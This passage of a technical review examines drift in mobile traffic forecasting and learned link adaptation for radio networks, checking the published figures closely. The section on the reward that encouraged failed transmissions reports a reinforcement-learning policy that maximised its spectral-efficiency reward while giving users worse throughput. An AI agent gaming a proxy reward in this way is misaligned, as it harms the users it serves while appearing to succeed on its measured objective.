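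### LEAF: four years of forecasts at a mobile operator

TUBO does not address lasting changes in traffic. Yuan and colleagues treat these as a separate problem, usually handled by retraining, but they note that rising forecast uncertainty could alert an operator to unfamiliar traffic.

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021; extended version published in 2023) examines lasting change at a major American mobile operator. The data cover a large city and its surroundings from January 2018 to March 2022. Each base station produced a daily record of 224 measurements. One data set follows the same 412 base stations throughout, and the other grows to 898 as the operator adds more.

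The models forecast six of these measurements 180 days ahead, because the operator needs at least that long to plan and install new capacity. Liu and colleagues scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error divided by the range of the measurement, and counted scores under 0.1 as very good.

The first test used models trained on 90 days of data ending in July 2018 and left unchanged. For download volume, the error jumped in April 2020, when the COVID-19 lockdown began, and came back down later that year. It climbed again from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. The error of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.116 over the whole period and stayed below 0.1 on 473 days. Errors rose at the same times for the other types of model plotted, including an LSTM, and for models trained on anything from one week to one year of data. The cause was therefore probably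 in the network's traffic rather than in one badly chosen model.

Different measurements drifted at different times. Forecast errors for the peak number of active users rose in the second half of 2019 because some data had been lost. An operator who saw only the error curve could easily mistake this fault in data collection for a change in users' behaviour.

Liu and colleagues looked for the causes by examining where the errors were concentrated. During the lockdown, the model greatly overestimated traffic at base stations with high past volumes, plausibly because people at home used their fixed broadband instead. An operator who trusted those forecasts might have installed equipment that nobody needed. In early 2022, most of the largest errors came from suburban base stations, whose users changed their movements after the winter break. Some of these stations had higher volumes than any in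 the training data. These explanations fit the dates and places of the errors, but they remain interpretations because the data contain no independent record of when or why demand changed.

### Why regular retraining was not enough

The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data at fixed intervals. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training CatBoost on the latest 14 days of data. The table shows the change in average error relative to a model that was never retrained, so negative numbers are improvements.

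| Retraining interval | Download volume | Peak users | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls | Number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −40.3% | −55.4% | +47.8% | −0.4% | 169 |
| 30 days | −30.7% | −43.7% | −0.8% | +2.8% | 39 |
| 90 days | −16.8% | −16.1% | +7.9% | +42.2% | 13 |
| 365 days | −2.3% | −5.1% | −6.0% | +6.1% | 3 |

More frequent retraining clearly improved forecasts of download volume, but weekly retraining raised the error for dropped calls by almost half. Dropped calls are usually low with occasional spikes, so two weeks of data may contain an unusual cluster of spikes or none at all, and a model trained on that data learns an unrepresentative pattern.

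Training on only recent data can also make forecasts worse. A model trained in April 2020 to forecast 180 days ahead would have been forecasting October, when traffic volumes had begun to return to their earlier pattern. Data from before the lockdown would have been a better guide, but fixed-window retraining had discarded it.

The exact figures for the spiky measurements deserve little weight. For gaps in voice calls, the table above gives a change of +42.2 per cent, but an appendix gives −2.65 per cent for what appears to be the same 90-day test on the same data. The contrast between steady and spiky measurements is more informative than any single number in the last two measurement columns.

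### How LEAF corrects a model

LEAF stands for Local Error Approximation of Features. It decides when to retrain and which data to use:

1. **Detect.** A statistical test compares the distribution of recent daily errors with that of earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ.
2. **Locate.** LEAF finds the inputs that matter most to the model, groups those that move together and takes one from each group. It divides that input's range into bins and computes the error in each. The result might show, for example, that the model does well at quiet base stations and badly at busy ones.
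3. **Retrain selectively.** LEAF discards some old examples from the bins with large errors, adds extra examples from the same bins, including recent ones, and retrains on the result. Examples from bins where the model still works well mostly stay.

A useful comparison is with "triggered" retraining, which uses the same alarm but simply retrains on the latest data. The difference between the two shows what steps 2 and 3 add. These are the results for CatBoost on the 412 fixed base stations, again relative to a model that nobody retrained:

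| Measurement | Every 30 days | Triggered | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −29.6% | −31.8% | −32.7% |
| Peak users | −44.9% | −35.1% | −46.6% |
| Download speed | −20.0% | −23.8% | −24.3% |
| Successful connections | −35.4% | −38.4% | −38.4% |
| Dropped calls | +2.4% | −4.2% | −3.6% |
| Gaps in voice calls | +3.4% | +44.6% | −6.2% |

For volume, speed and connections, LEAF improved on triggered retraining by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the benefit came from retraining at the right time. Its choice of training data mattered much more for peak users and voice gaps, where retraining only on the latest data can produce large errors. Some of its advantage on peak users came from recovering more quickly from the lost data. LEAF also retrained 10 to 77 per cent fewer times than the 30-day schedule.

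Liu and colleagues conclude that LEAF consistently beats both alternatives, but their tables don't fully support this. On the growing network, the basic version did worse than triggered retraining on four of the six measurements. A version with the best number of input groups did better on five, but that number was chosen after seeing the results. With an LSTM, the errors for download volume and connections were slightly higher with LEAF than with no retraining. The thresholds for discarding and adding examples suited this data set, and another operator might have to find its own.

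### Newer methods: testing inputs, updating online and correcting outputs

LEAF can raise an alarm only after the true values arrive, whereas a test on the inputs can run before then. Tziouvaras and colleagues, whose winter and spring radio readings illustrated drift earlier, built an input test called ALERT. It trains a small neural network on the original data, passes the original and new data through it, and applies two statistical tests to both the raw data and the network's internal representation of them. The representation is meant to contain less noise, so that a real change is easier to detect.

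On the radio-positioning data, ALERT flagged 9 of 10 changed data sets and gave 1 false alarm on 20 unchanged ones. The best of ten standard tests flagged 8 but gave 10 false alarms, each of which would have triggered unnecessary retraining. In detecting faulty radio links, ALERT flagged 4 of 5 changed sets with no false alarms. Its F1 scores, which reflect both missed changes and false alarms, were 0.90 and 0.88 for the two tasks, against 0.56 and 0.60 for the best standard tests. Neither task involved traffic forecasts, and a few dozen data sets are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

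Other systems update the model continuously. Manias, Chouman and Shami (2022), in *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks*, tested an early design on a working prototype of a 5G core, the part of a mobile network behind the base stations. Their model predicted the size of each device's next packet. The system raised an alarm and trained the model further whenever a batch's error was more than two standard deviations above the normal mean. When new devices began downloading somewhat larger images, this extra training reduced the number of alarms by 81 to 84 per cent. With much larger images, the reduction was only 32 to 35 per cent.

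*Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MGSTC, a system that updates its forecasting model in two ways. It adjusts the model slightly after every batch of data. It also compares the latest forecasting loss with the average of recent losses, and if the difference passes a threshold, it trains the model for several rounds on a mixture of recent and older examples. The table gives the squared error on four public data sets, where lower is better.

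| Data set | No updates | Small updates only | Small updates plus drift-triggered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.291 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Taiwan | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.315 |
| AIIA | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.393 |
| Bihar | 1.065 | 1.064 | 1.049 |

The loss test and the heavier training reduced the error by only about 1 to 3 per cent beyond what small updates achieved, so most of the improvement on the Milan and Taiwan data came from the routine updates. The Milan test also favours updating because the original model was trained on just five days of data and then tested on 55. Fu and colleagues' main example of drift in Milan is the difference between holidays, weekdays and weekends, and a model trained on a full year could learn much of that from the calendar.

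A third approach leaves the model alone and corrects what it produces. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* borrows the PID controller, a standard device for keeping a machine at a set speed or temperature. If e is the latest forecast error, the correction is

K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (change in e since the last step)

The first term responds to the current error, the second removes a persistent bias, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. Suppose forecasts are suddenly 30 units too low in every interval, K₂ is 0.1 and the other two coefficients are zero. The error then shrinks from 30 to 27, then to 24.3, and is about 10 after ten intervals. Each cell needs only three stored numbers and a few multiplications, which is far less computation than retraining.

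The tests added artificial changes, such as a slowly growing hotspot, to real traffic from Milan. The largest reported cut in average error, 30.18 per cent, was for the more elaborate of two forecasting models. That model had the larger error in all 16 cells listed in the paper, so feedback had more to correct. For the simpler and more accurate model, the cut was 12.74 per cent in the same scenario and 6 to 9 per cent in the others.

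An operator would have to apply this correction before adding a safety margin. Otherwise, the controller would compare measured demand with a deliberately high forecast, treat the margin as a persistent error and gradually remove it.

### What drift detectors miss

An input test such as ALERT could miss an app update that makes evening videos use twice as much data. At five in the afternoon, the hour, the day and the traffic so far would all look ordinary, so the model would forecast an ordinary evening and underestimate the traffic. Tziouvaras and colleagues define this change in the relationship between inputs and later traffic separately from the change in inputs that ALERT is built to detect.

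Error tests can detect such a change, but only after enough bad forecasts have accumulated. Suppose that, in the previous section's example, mean demand rises above 100 while the operator keeps capacity at 125.6. Demand has a standard deviation of 20. If an alarm sounds when the average error since the change exceeds three times its standard error, which is 20/√n after n intervals, a rise of size s typically triggers it after (60/s)² intervals.

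| Rise in mean demand | Intervals before a typical alarm | Extra cost per interval | Extra cost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 10 | 36 | 5.4 | 193 |
| 5 | 144 | 1.2 | 175 |

With five-minute intervals, the alarm takes 20 minutes to detect the largest rise and 12 hours to detect the smallest. The total damage is similar because small changes do less damage per interval but go unnoticed for longer. Real detectors would usually be slower, since the start of the change is unknown and successive errors tend to be similar. A more sensitive threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

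A burst that lasts one interval ends before the average error changes much, so a test based on that average offers little protection against the bursts TUBO addresses. LEAF's detector also tracks a single daily error value for all base stations, so it may miss serious forecasting problems at a few of them.

The forecast horizon adds to the delay. MGSTC's forecasts for Milan cover the next ten hours, so in live use the operator could measure each forecast's full error only ten hours later. Until then, only limits on the controller's actions, such as a minimum capacity for each service, can contain the damage from a bad forecast. LEAF forecasts 180 days ahead, so the operator may already have built the wrong equipment by the time it can measure the error.

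## Ericsson's learned link adaptation: design and simulator tests

Link adaptation, which sets the data rate of each radio transmission, gets feedback within milliseconds, while an operator may wait hours to find out how wrong a traffic forecast was. Base stations already use link-adaptation feedback in a hand-written outer-loop rule. Researchers at Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker, trained an agent to replace this rule and tested it in a simulator, partly under conditions outside its training.

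### The outer-loop rule

The hand-written method has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop converts the phone's latest report into an estimate of signal quality in decibels, then looks up the fastest data rate that should work at that level. The outer loop adds an offset to the estimate before the lookup. It raises the offset by a step u after each success and lowers it by a step d after each failure. *SALAD* (2025) calls this the industry standard since 3G.

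The ratio of the two steps determines the error rate. If a share ε of blocks fail, the offset changes on average by

(1 − ε) × u − ε × d

per block. When failures are rare, this is positive, so the offset rises, the base station picks faster rates and failures become more common. When failures are frequent, the offset falls. The two effects balance where

d / u = (1 − ε) / ε

For a 10 per cent error rate, the downward step must be 0.9/0.1, or 9, times the upward one. *LOLLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same balance as ε = u/(u + d), and its steps of 0.1 decibels up and 1.0 down give an error rate of 9.1 per cent. *From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as d = u/(1/ε − 1), which divides where it should multiply and so makes the downward step a ninth of the upward one. A base station that used this formula would drift towards a 90 per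 cent error rate.

The rule corrects itself slowly, especially upwards. Suppose the steps are 0.1 decibels up and 0.9 down, and the phone's reports suddenly start to understate the signal by 5 decibels. The base station needs 50 successes in a row to catch up. That takes 50 milliseconds if the phone receives a block every millisecond, but five seconds if it receives one every 100 milliseconds. By then the signal has probably changed again. Larger steps would shorten the wait, but *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Tuning-Free Link Adaptation* (2020) notes that they make the offset swing around its target.

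The 10 per cent target is a convention. According to You et al., the error rate that gives the highest throughput ranges from 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the environment. A learned agent can therefore beat the standard rule partly by settling at a better error rate, which an engineer might also have found by tuning the target.

### One packet as one episode

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace both loops with a single neural network. For each transmission, the network estimates a value, Q, for each of 28 possible rates, and the base station uses the rate with the highest estimate.

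In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete run of decisions and rewards. Here, an episode covers one data packet, from its first transmission until the phone decodes it or the base station stops after five attempts. The agent may pick a different rate for each retransmission. Because each episode covers only one packet, every phone in every simulated cell can supply examples for the same policy.

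The network's inputs fall into two groups. Some describe the surroundings and change slowly, such as the antennas, bandwidth and transmission power of the serving cell and its strongest neighbours. They also include the type of phone, because two makes of phone can report different signal quality on the same channel. The other inputs change quickly:

- recent reports of signal quality and of how many parallel data streams the channel supports
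- recent successes and failures, and the rates used for them
- the amount of data waiting for the phone
- the number of times the base station has already sent this packet.

Old information can mislead the agent, so Demirel and colleagues discount it by age. They record a success as 1 and a failure as −1, then multiply by 1 − age/W, where W is the longest age that still counts. If W is 100 milliseconds, a failure from 25 milliseconds ago counts as −0.75, and one from 150 milliseconds ago counts as 0. Signal reports and past rates keep their full value until they reach age W, after which a marker value of −1 replaces them. A sensible W depends on how long the channel stays roughly the same, which is a shorter time for a phone in a fast car. The outer-loop rule has no such discount, so its offset stays where the last block left it, even if that block was sent several seconds ago.

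### A reward that encouraged failed transmissions

After attempt n, the agent receives the reward

r_n = SE_n × δ_n − α × n × (1 − δ_n)

Here δ_n is 1 if the phone decodes the packet on attempt n and 0 if it doesn't. SE_n is the spectral efficiency, the amount of data delivered per unit of spectrum and time, so a faster rate brings a larger reward if the phone decodes the packet. The penalty for failure grows with n, so each further failure of the same packet is penalized more than the last. The designers choose the weight α, which sets how much failures matter compared with speed. The discount γ is 1, so a reward on the third attempt counts as much as one on the first.

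When α is zero, the reward doesn't penalize failed attempts. Suppose one rate carries 4 units of data and works the first time, while another carries 4.4 units but works only on the third attempt, once the phone has combined all three. The faster rate earns the full 4.4 when the packet arrives, so the agent picks it, even though it delivers about 1.5 units per transmission instead of 4. When α is 0.5 and attempts are numbered from 1, the two failures subtract 0.5 and 1, so the faster rate scores 2.9 and the agent picks the slower one.

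Demirel and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in α, and the results followed this pattern.

| α | Block errors | Spectral efficiency at high speed, against the outer-loop rule | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 10% | About +40% | Lower than at 0.5, and below the outer-loop rule for a single phone |
| 0.5 | In between | About +30% | Highest of the three |
| 2 | Low single digits | About +15% | Lower than at 0.5 |

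The α = 0 policy is a clear example of an agent that scores well on its reward but gives users worse service. It beat the other two policies on spectral efficiency, the quantity in its reward, in all five benchmarks, so it would have passed a test that measured only spectral efficiency. The damage appeared only in throughput and block errors, neither of which the reward included when α was zero.

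Demirel and colleagues report that throughput peaks near α = 0.5, but they tested only three settings, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. It may also differ between users, because a penalty of 0.5 is small relative to a spectral efficiency of 6 but large relative to one of 0.5. The same α therefore favours more cautious rates for phones with weak signals. In the single-phone tests, the policy did choose slightly slower rates than the outer-loop rule at longer distances, which raised throughput by reducing retransmissions.

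Wang and colleagues adjust the penalty α during training instead of choosing it by hand. The training maximises throughput subject to a limit on the error rate, raising the penalty when errors exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. An operator can specify an error rate of 1 per cent for an industrial robot or 10 per cent for video without guessing which penalty achieves it. The agent outputs an offset for the existing lookup table rather than a rate, so an output near zero leaves the base station with its standard behaviour.

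### Training on randomised networks

An agent trained in one simulated cell may learn behaviour that suits only that cell. Domain randomisation counters this by varying the simulator's settings from run to run, so the agent must perform well across many settings to earn a high reward. Demirel and colleagues varied cell size, bandwidth, transmission power, antennas, traffic, the number and speed of phones, the share of phones indoors and the quality of their receivers.

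They combined 1,500 random settings with 160 random seeds, which determine details such as where phones stand, to get 240,000 scenarios. Each scenario simulated five seconds of network time. Together they covered about two weeks and produced about 3 billion training samples. The listed values allow well over a million combinations, so the training covered a small fraction of them. Without expert constraints, randomisation can generate physically impossible networks, and too much variety can make training unstable.

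The training system ran 40 copies of the policy, called actors, in parallel, and each actor controlled 14 simulations at once. The actors sent their experience to a shared memory. A separate program, the learner, drew samples from that memory, favouring those where its estimates had been furthest off. It sent an updated policy to the actors roughly every five seconds.

The actors also differed in how often they tried a random rate, from 40 per cent of decisions to about one in 6,000 by the paper's formula. Some actors therefore kept testing rates that looked bad, in case the estimates were wrong.

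At the reported speed of 132 samples per second per actor, generating 3 billion samples takes almost a week. This is a large training run for a policy that only chooses among 28 numbers, but an equipment maker can spread the cost over every base station that uses it.

### Gains in five benchmarks

The baseline was an outer-loop rule with a 10 per cent error target, which Demirel and colleagues describe as the most common choice in live 5G networks. "Constant traffic" in the table means data is always waiting for every phone. The single-phone row gives approximate values read along the cell's radius. The other figures are averages for a neural network with six layers of 256 units, the size used in the main tests.

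| Benchmark | Conditions | Throughput gain | Spectral efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | One cell, one outdoor phone, constant traffic | About 2–5% | Not listed |
| B2(a) | Three cells with 4-element antennas, constant traffic | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| B2(b) | Three cells with 64-element antennas, constant traffic | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| B3 | Three cells, bursty mobile broadband | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| B4 | Three cells, phones at 100–200 km/h, constant traffic | 19.3% | 29.6% |
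| B5 | Nine cells, file transfers and chat | 6.4% | 5.7% |

The gain is largest at high speed, where signal reports go out of date quickly and the outer loop has little time to adjust. It is smallest for a single phone without interference, a case engineers optimised the outer-loop rule for. Even there, the agent gained about 2 per cent near the base station and at the edge of the cell, and 4 to 5 per cent in between.

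The headline gains of about 10 and 20 per cent were both measured with constant traffic. Most phones receive data in bursts. In B5, the benchmark meant to represent realistic traffic, the gain was about 6 per cent. That would still be valuable to an operator, since it comes from software and needs no new spectrum.

These figures come from a comparison of eight network designs, which apparently used 40,000 training scenarios. The policy used in the main tests learned from six times as many and gained a little over 20 per cent at high speed, so the extra scenarios seem to have added little at that speed.

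The choice of network design mattered more under bursty traffic. Gains in B3 ranged from 4.5 to 8.4 per cent across the eight networks and did not rise steadily with network size. Demirel and colleagues preferred the six-layer network partly because it scored highest in B3, then used B3 again to judge the final policy. Selecting a network on a benchmark tends to inflate its score there, so the B3 gain may be a little lower in new tests. This bias hardly matters at high speed, because all eight networks gained between 18.7 and 21.4 per cent.

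The baseline also kept its 10 per cent target in every benchmark. Since the best target varies with conditions, a rule with a target tuned for each benchmark would have been harder to beat. It is unknown how much of the 6 to 20 per cent gain would remain against such a rule.

### One general policy or several specialised ones

A general policy is attractive to a company like Ericsson because an operator with thousands of cells would otherwise have to train, store, check and update thousands of models for each function it automates. Soldati, Ghadimi and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Demirel's, had already argued for general models in *Design Principles for Model Generalization and Scalable AI Integration* (2023). *ARIADNE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains an agent for a particular site in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. The agent's reward levelled off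 at a good value in three channel settings. This suggests that the training method works in each, but it doesn't test whether a policy trained in one would work in another.

Demirel and colleagues compared their general policy with a specialised one that had the same neural network and number of training scenarios. The specialised policy's scenarios all had constant traffic and came from two of the five benchmarks, B2 and B4, with only the random seeds changed.

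In B2 and B4, the general policy performed about as well as the policy trained specifically for these tests. This is a good result, since much of the general policy's training was on other conditions.

The general policy did better under the traffic that the specialised one had never met. The abstract reports "up to 4x and 2x throughput gains" in B3 and B5, which sounds as though a cell carried four times as much data. The other figures rule this out. If the general policy carried 8.4 per cent more than the outer-loop rule in B3, and this were four times what the specialised policy carried, the specialised policy would have lost 73 per cent of the baseline's throughput. The factors must be ratios between the two policies' gains over the outer-loop rule:

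| Benchmark | General policy's gain | Reported factor | Implied gain of specialised policy | Implied difference in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 8.4% | 4 | 2.1% | About 6% |
| B5 | 6.4% | 2 | 3.2% | About 3% |

The last two columns give the right scale but are estimates, because the general gains come from the comparison of network designs and the factors are rounded. Under unfamiliar traffic, the specialised policy seems to have performed slightly better than the outer-loop rule, although specialisation removed most of the possible gain.

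The specialised policy did worse than the old method in one place, close to the base station in B1, where the signal is nearly perfect. It chose rates that were too low and lost throughput. All its training networks had several cells, so its training probably never included a channel free of interference from neighbouring cells.

In B3 and B5, Demirel and colleagues compared the general policy with a specialised policy trained for different conditions. They did not train a policy only on bursty traffic. Such a policy might match or beat the general one in B3, since the specialised policy matched it in B2 and B4.

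### Compressing a general policy for older hardware

A general policy needs a fairly large neural network, and base stations have little room for one. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026) say in *When AI has no time to think* that the deciding factor is whether a model is simple enough to run in the worst-case time available, which is measured in microseconds. Link adaptation typically has less than ten microseconds, and the hardware often limits a model to a few tens of kilobytes. The six-layer network has about 340,000 parameters, or roughly 1.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

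Those hardware limits come from Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, who tried to shrink a policy without losing its breadth. They used the same form of reward and 28 rates. (They number attempts from zero, which makes a packet's first failure free and penalises only later ones.) Their method, distillation, trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher":

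1. They trained a teacher with about 105,000 parameters on 5,000 randomised simulations. On average, it gave users 12 per cent more throughput than the outer-loop rule.
2. They ran the finished teacher in 1,000 more randomised simulations and recorded its value estimates for all 28 rates in about 20 million situations.
3. They trained students with about 15,000, 5,000 and 3,500 parameters to reproduce the teacher's preferences.

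Even the smallest student, at a thirtieth of the teacher's size, stayed within 1 per cent of the teacher's throughput in all three test scenarios. Its block error rate was 5 to 7 per cent higher in relative terms, so a rate of 10 per cent would become about 10.6 per cent.

A network of the student's size trained from scratch by reinforcement learning did much worse, with throughput 10 to 25 per cent below the teacher's. If the teacher's average 12 per cent advantage over the outer-loop rule held in each scenario, the small network did no better than that rule and sometimes clearly worse. It mostly used a few rates and hardly ever used the fastest ones. A network this small can evidently represent a good policy, since the student did, but this network didn't learn one by trial and error.

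Distillation also offers a compromise between general and specialised training. Khosravi and colleagues trained three teachers for three kinds of network and merged them into one student. The smallest merged student had at most 2.8 per cent lower throughput than its teachers. An operator could train specialists in laboratories or on test drives, where experiments disturb few customers, and still have only one model to maintain. However, merging loses slightly more throughput than distilling a single general teacher.

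### Graph attention in nine cells

The main policy receives information about neighbouring cells as a list of numbers. Demirel and colleagues also tried a graph, in which each cell is a node and links connect the phone's own cell to the neighbours it can hear. A small graph network summarises the slow-changing facts about those cells, and the rest of the policy takes this summary together with the fast-changing inputs.

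They tested two kinds of graph network. A graph convolutional network combines information from the neighbours using a fixed formula. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so a powerful one on a busy frequency can count for more than a distant, idle one.

In small deployments, the graph versions performed about as well as the plain one. In a nine-cell version of B2(b), the attention network achieved about 30 per cent more than either alternative. Since the convolutional network had the same graph and gained nothing from it, the benefit appears to come from the learned weights.

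Demirel and colleagues describe the 30 per cent as higher throughput, but it may be a ratio of gains, as the factors of 4 and 2 were, because the chart shows gains over the outer-loop rule. If so, a gain of 13 per cent would become about 17 per cent, which is useful but far smaller than 30 per cent more data. They simulated no more than nine cells to save simulation time, so it is also unknown whether the advantage grows in a city with hundreds.

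### How unfamiliar the test conditions were

Demirel and colleagues say that the agent did not directly encounter the benchmark conditions in training. This is very likely true of whole combinations of settings, since training used 1,500 of more than a million, but most of the individual values were in the training set. The table covers the four benchmarks with several cells.

| Setting | Training | Benchmarks B2–B5 |
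|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | 3.5 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| Cell radius | 166–1,200 m | 166 m |
| Bandwidth | 20–100 MHz | 20 MHz |
| Transmission power | 20–100 W | 20 W |
| Phone receiver | Four types | One of the four |
| Phone speed | Up to 108 km/h | 2.4 km/h, but 100–200 km/h in B4 |
| Share of phones indoors | 20–80% | 80%, but none in B4 |
| Traffic | Constant and mobile broadband | B5 adds new file-transfer and chat patterns |

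B2 and B3 therefore test whether the agent can handle new combinations of familiar settings. A network of thousands of cells requires this ability, but it is easier than handling values outside the training range. The benchmarks also use the smallest cell, the narrowest bandwidth and the lowest power on the list, so they give no separate result for the large, high-powered cells common in rural areas.

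B4 is the strongest evidence that the general policy works beyond its training conditions. Its phones are all outdoors and travel at up to almost twice the highest training speed, yet the general policy matched the specialised policy, which was trained at these speeds. B5 also goes beyond training in its traffic and perhaps in its size. The paper's text describes training scenarios with three radio sites, like B5, but its parameter table lists one. The isolated cell in B1 was also new, but simpler than the training networks.

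The fixed carrier frequency is the largest gap, because operators use many bands. B4 partly fills it, because how fast a radio channel changes depends on speed multiplied by frequency. The channel to a phone moving at 200 km/h on 3.5 GHz changes about as fast as it would at 100 km/h on 7 GHz. Bands also differ in range and in how well signals pass through walls, and none of the benchmarks varied these properties.

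The agent was also trained and tested in the same simulator. If the simulator misrepresents interference or how phones report their signals, the agent may have learned to exploit the mistake, which would raise its score on every benchmark. Only measurements on real equipment can reveal such an error. Ericsson (2025) had announced a first field test of learned link adaptation, with Bell Canada, three months before the simulator study appeared.

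## Learned link adaptation on radio hardware and in live networks

A live base station has to transmit in the next slot even if an agent has not yet chosen a data rate, whereas a simulator can pause until it has. The real radio channel may also differ from the simulated one. Since 2025, researchers have tested learned link adaptation on real radios, and several operators have tried a commercial version on their own networks.

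### The Xiamen prototype and decision delay

Decision delay is the time an agent takes to turn its latest information into a choice. You et al., most of them at Xiamen University, measured it on a 4G base station that they built from a laptop and a software radio, which does most of its signal processing in software. Choosing a rate took about 0.5 milliseconds, and one training step took about 6 milliseconds. Slots in 4G and 5G last between 0.0625 and 1 millisecond. Even with the longest slots, an agent that trained before each decision would choose its rate six or seven slots late.

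The prototype keeps learning while it serves a phone, so it needs both steps. It separates them as follows:

1. A main neural network trains in a separate program, once every 50 slots, on a store of recent results.
2. The base station's own software holds two copies of that network. One copy chooses rates while the other receives the latest version from the main network, and then they swap roles. Updates arrive every 500 slots, or half a second.
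3. The base station waits at most 0.5 milliseconds for a choice. If none arrives, it reuses the previous rate.

About 90 per cent of choices took less than 0.5 milliseconds, so the base station presumably reused the old rate about one time in ten. Half a millisecond is fast enough for 4G, whose slots last 1 millisecond, but it spans eight slots at the shortest 5G setting. It is also about 50 times the 10-microsecond limit that Soldati and colleagues at Ericsson give for commercial link adaptation.

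Feedback is also delayed, because the base station prepares each block four slots ahead and the acknowledgement takes another eight. The agent must therefore match each result with what it observed 12 slots earlier. Its reward for a decoded block is the block's size divided by the number of attempts. A fast rate that needs three attempts earns only a third of its block size, which removes the incentive that skewed Ericsson's policy when failures carried no penalty.

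You et al. tested the agent in a laboratory with one receiver and data always waiting to be sent. They compared it with the outer-loop rule and with BayesLA, which estimates each rate's chance of success from past results. When someone carried the receiver around the room, the agent delivered about 70 per cent more data than the outer-loop rule and 40 per cent more than BayesLA. Its block error rate was 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the outer-loop rule and 23 per cent for BayesLA. When the receiver stood still, the agent was only slightly ahead.

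The 70 per cent figure overstates the agent's advantage. You and colleagues set the outer-loop rule's upward step to 0.001 decibels because that worked best for the stationary receiver, then kept it for the moving one. At that step, correcting a 5-decibel error takes 5,000 successful transmissions, or at least five seconds, compared with 50 at the usual step. A step tuned for walking might have removed much of the agent's advantage.

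Another test replayed the recorded signal quality in a simulator with slower feedback. A delay of 8 milliseconds cut the agent's throughput by 6.9 per cent and the outer-loop rule's by about 30 per cent, so the agent's lead grew from roughly 50 per cent to roughly 100 per cent. On the real prototype, which had the same delay, the lead was 70 per cent. The simulator seems to have overstated the gain, even though it used measurements from the same laboratory.

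In these simulations the agent took about 12 seconds to learn a good policy. Many phone downloads finish sooner, so a commercial version would need to start from a policy trained elsewhere.

### LOLLA: learning under an error limit

LOLLA starts from a policy trained to correct the base station's signal estimate under a limit on the error rate. It controls the uplink, from phone to base station. The base station decodes each uplink block itself, so it has the result without waiting for a report.

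Wang and colleagues built LOLLA to run beside production base-station software, but all their results come from simulated channels. With an error target of 9.1 per cent, its lead over the outer-loop rule depended heavily on how fast the phone moved:

| Phone speed | LOLLA's throughput | Gain over the outer-loop rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | 283–290 Mbps for all adaptive methods | Almost none |
| 15 km/h | 284 Mbps | 15% |
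| 31 km/h | 250 Mbps | 46% |
| 62 km/h | 179 Mbps | 92% |
| 123 km/h | 77 Mbps | 75% |

These tests were unusually harsh because in every slot the simulator had a 30 per cent chance of picking a new signal level between −5 and 25 decibels. At 31 km/h, the level changed every 1.5 centimetres of travel on average. Interference can change that fast, but the average strength of a signal normally changes over metres. Wang and colleagues also trained a version for constant signal levels and a 5 per cent error target, and at the same speed it carried about as much data as the outer-loop rule. The 46 per cent gain therefore seems to need both a moving phone and large, frequent jumps in signal level.

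Much of the gain also came from detailed channel measurements. The full agent, which sees them, reached 254 Mbps, while a version limited to recent rates and their results reached 185 Mbps and the outer-loop rule reached 171 Mbps. Wang and colleagues did not test a hand-written rule that used those measurements, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of learning from the value of the extra data.

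The most important result concerns the error limit. Wang and colleagues trained the policy only on channels without a direct line of sight between phone and base station, then tested it on a channel that had one. They ran the same test on a second agent, which picks the rate directly instead of correcting the signal estimate.

| Method | Familiar channel: throughput, errors | Line-of-sight channel: throughput, errors |
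|---|---|---|
| LOLLA | 254 Mbps, 9.0% | 165 Mbps, 27.0% |
| Agent that picks the rate directly | 259 Mbps, 9.5% | 112 Mbps, 52.7% |
| Outer-loop rule | 171 Mbps, 9.6% | 144 Mbps, 9.7% |

LOLLA's errors rose to three times the limit. The penalty that enforces the limit acts only during training, so nothing corrected the error rate once the policy was in use. The outer-loop rule met its target because it adjusts after every block. LOLLA still carried 15 per cent more data than the rule, whereas the other agent carried 23 per cent less, so keeping the old lookup table limited the damage. When the training included both kinds of channel, LOLLA's error rate on line-of-sight channels fell to 9.4 per cent and its throughput on them fell to 159 Mbps. Engineers can apply this remedy only if they know about the missing condition in advance.

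LOLLA is also faster than the Xiamen prototype. On a data-centre graphics processor, the whole loop from measurement to applied rate took a median of 355 microseconds for one phone and 361 for eight. A slot at this setting lasts 500 microseconds, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many decisions missed the slot.

### SALAD: faster correction without a trained policy

*SALAD*, from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA and ETH Zürich, keeps the outer-loop rule's habit of correcting itself in use but varies the size of the correction. It has no trained policy. After each block, it updates its estimate of signal quality by

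k × (predicted chance of failure − result)

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose k is 1 decibel. If the predicted chance of failure is 10 per cent, a success raises the estimate by 0.1 and a failure lowers it by 0.9, just as under the outer-loop rule. If the base station tries a rate that it expects to fail 99 per cent of the time and the phone decodes the block anyway, the estimate jumps by 0.99. A failure at that rate would lower it by only 0.01.

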